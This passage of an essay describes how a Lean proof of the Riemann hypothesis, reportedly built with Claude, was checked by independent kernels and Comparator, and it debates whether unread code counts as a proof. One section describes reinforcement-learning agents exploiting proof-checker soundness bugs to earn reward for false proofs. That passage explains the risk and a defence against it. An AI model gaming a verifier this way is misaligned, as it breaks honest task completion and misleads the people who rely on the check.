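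Number theorists learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the Fermat project. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, and the code follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof. It covers only prime exponents from 17 up, but other people had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes. Buzzard was excited because he has doubts about the literature in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems linking different parts of number theory, and he expects machines to flag papers that rely on results "known to the experts".

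Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it appears to prove. A file can redefine a familiar term, add an axiom, or contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write to mark a gap to fill later. On a Lean forum, Rute (2025) reported that a colleague wanted every open problem in two collections to have its own standalone file. If someone then posted a bad solution, anyone could paste it into an online editor and show that it didn't compile, changed the statement or assumed extra axioms. Rute thought this would mostly be useful against cranks.

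A program called Comparator now does much of this job. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator Leo de Moura, gives a small example. A challenge file contains a number called "large" and the statement that 37 is less than it, with "sorry" in place of both the number and the proof. A solution fills in 38 and a proof that 37 < 38. Because the statement comes from the challenge file, whoever writes the solution can't quietly replace it with an easier one.

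### Could the proof exploit a bug?

A soundness bug in a proof checker lets it accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to ruin everything. Suppose the kernel accepted a proof that 1 = 0. Take any complex number s, and let d be its real part minus 1/2. Then

d = 1 × d = 0 × d = 0,

so every complex number has real part 1/2, including every zero of ζ. This would be a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

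Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, and de Moura published a postmortem on it at the start of August. Buzzard notes that some people cite the bug as a reason to think a Lean check means little, since Lean may have other bugs and AI systems will exploit them. De Moura also warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. This can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its code, exploiting a bug that lets false proofs pass earns the same reward as proving a theorem, and nobody could find the exploit by skimming 17 million lines.

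The remedy is to run the same proof through checkers that different people have written in different programming languages, so that an exploit has to work in all of them. This protects much better than a second language model does, because a programmer who writes a new kernel has no reason to copy another kernel's mistakes. The checkers could still share a flaw if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. That makes a contradiction in the logic about as unlikely as one in the set theory that mathematicians already use.

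### One day of checking

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because ζ is undefined there, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement long before anyone had a proof to offer. Mathlib also contains a proof that its ζ equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the sum converges. Only one smooth extension of that sum exists, so the definition is unlikely to be wrong.

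Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code independently, and dozens of others reported the same outcome. Sutherland and the others all got the same export file, a plain record of the proof's logical steps.

Volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a short file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The code depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a search found no "sorry".

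**The kernel.** Several checkers accepted the export file, which can't run any malicious code the Lean files might have contained. One of them, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is consistent.

The communities certified the proof slightly before the last checks finished. According to Maier, Lean's default kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November, and the main Comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for, was also unfinished. Lean's own checker had already accepted every module individually, so there was little left to worry about.

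A consequence of the proof had meanwhile passed a complete Comparator run. Robin's inequality concerns σ(n), the sum of all the numbers that divide n. It says that for every n above 5,040,

σ(n) < eᵞ n ln(ln n),

where eᵞ is about 1.781. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,878. Mathematicians knew that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalisation to prove it. Anyone who is uneasy about the definition of ζ can therefore read a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

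### What is left for the expert

Only the first question needs much mathematics. Somebody has to know the Riemann hypothesis and read a few lines to check that the statement in Mathlib matches it. The other three need computers, patience and some skill with Lean. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checking that they were internally consistent, but admits to having understood none of them.

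This is far better evidence than any referee's reading. Such strong evidence was needed because cranks and serious mathematicians claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose that one such claim in 1,000 is right. By the approval formula, a checker that accepts every correct proof must pass fewer than about one wrong proof in 100,000 for its approval to give 99% confidence. No human or AI reader in any of the experiments came close to that rate. Several independent kernels together plausibly do, though nobody has measured their combined false acceptance rate.

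People also did not have to trust the author or his employer, because the kernels' results do not depend on who wrote the code or what they had to gain. Alpöge made his announcement a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which might have been a reason to doubt an ordinary paper. He rejected the obvious cynical explanation for the timing. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

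The formal proof also rules out the most common fault in First Proof's second round, where a key step relied on a source that didn't support it. Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so a citation to a paper can't take the place of a proof. Any result it uses from the literature that isn't in Mathlib has to be proved in the code, which helps explain the length.

Luckily, Mathlib already contained the statement. Its contributors had no stake in Alpöge's proof and couldn't have written the definitions to suit it. If the same system had proved the Hodge conjecture, specialists would first have needed more than a day to read over 10,000 lines of definitions.

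### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Buzzard said after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Few people dispute that, but opinions differ on how much it matters.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians value proofs because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a doubter can check a proof alone, but only if people can grasp its ideas and pass them on.

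This is a fair account of what proofs have done for most of history, but it depends heavily on the phrase "in principle". No individual could realistically check the whole classification of finite simple groups from journal articles, yet few mathematicians refuse to call it proved. In one way the Riemann code requires less trust in other people, because a doubter with a large enough computer can rerun the entire check, as dozens of people did within a day. They still have to rely on hardware and software, which was Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour theorem.

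De Toffoli and Duede's definition also has an odd consequence. If specialists spent the next two years simplifying the code and explaining it to each other, without adding any new mathematics, the code would at some point become a proof, even though their work had removed no reason to doubt the theorem. It seems clearer to say that a good written proof both establishes that a theorem is true and shows why, and that the code has so far done only the first.

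Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, made a more personal objection a week before the release, writing about OpenAI's papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he won't know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He describes Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic who challenges each step of an argument. Mathematicians also need to be that sceptic themselves, because they build intuition by challenging their own mental pictures.

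Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets a circle three times, and failing will convince them. This describes well how people learn, but it is a risky way to establish facts, because people can be thoroughly convinced of something false, as Voevodsky was of his own lemma. Someone who tries to picture continuous curves converging to one with a break may also fail, and conclude that the false theorem behind the ε/3 argument is true.

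So "authority" is accurate, but it covers very different kinds of evidence. An author's fame is weak evidence that a proof is correct, as the case of Voevodsky and Kapranov showed. Several kernels are an authority that people can test, which makes them a better source than Alice is for Hardwig's Bob, who knows a theorem through her. But Friedman is right about what the certificate leaves out. A list of accepted modules doesn't teach anyone number theory, whereas a teacher's objection shows a student which intuition is wrong.

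By contrast, Hales, who spent more than a decade formalising the Kepler conjecture, cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. By that standard, the Riemann code was valuable from its first day, because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis or its generalisation. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller gave a fast test that decides for certain whether a number is prime, provided that the generalised hypothesis holds. That condition has now been proved, and people can rely on the test without understanding theta lifts. (A slower test has worked without any assumption since 2002.)

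Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. According to Torres, he ranked three AI-assisted results that came out on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that an idealised fluid can break down, followed by a readable but incomplete one for the Navier–Stokes equations without outside forces, and then the Lean-only Riemann proof. This is more useful than arguing over the word "proof", because it shows what work remains. The Riemann proof came last even though within a day it had passed checks that no incomplete written proof could pass, so the ranking does not measure reliability.

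Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition and refereeing. He hopes that a theorem eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", and most people will agree if the first proof is 17 million lines long.

### What specialists have found in the code

Mathematicians began working to understand the proof within hours, with a lot of help from AI. After seeing an AI-led breakdown of the argument, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program and of arithmetic geometry, which studies whole-number equations with geometric tools.

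Rubinstein went further and began a guide to the proof, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory. It covers only the original zeta function. The first draft, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It leaves the main inequality unproved, reducing it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full.

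Thirteen hypotheses are few enough for a number theorist to examine individually, by testing each one, trying to prove it another way, or comparing it with the corresponding part of the Lean code. But the kernels have verified only the code, so the guide could differ from it in the way that Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof.

The code has also shrunk. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for its generalisation. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it.

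That changes what "too long to read" means. Suppose a specialist can follow 100 lines of Lean an hour, which is only a guess, and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 94 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 20 months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 5 months |

Reading the original would take more than a working lifetime, and reading either of the new editions would be a long research project. The compact edition may well be slower to read per line, because people who shorten code tend to remove the parts that help a reader. Reading every line is probably not the best way to learn the ideas anyway. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and he plans to write it up properly and give talks.

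Other people are already giving them. The number theorist Jack Thorne spoke at Cambridge on 1 December, ten days after mathematicians learned that the theorem was true. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into the main lecture theatre to hear him.
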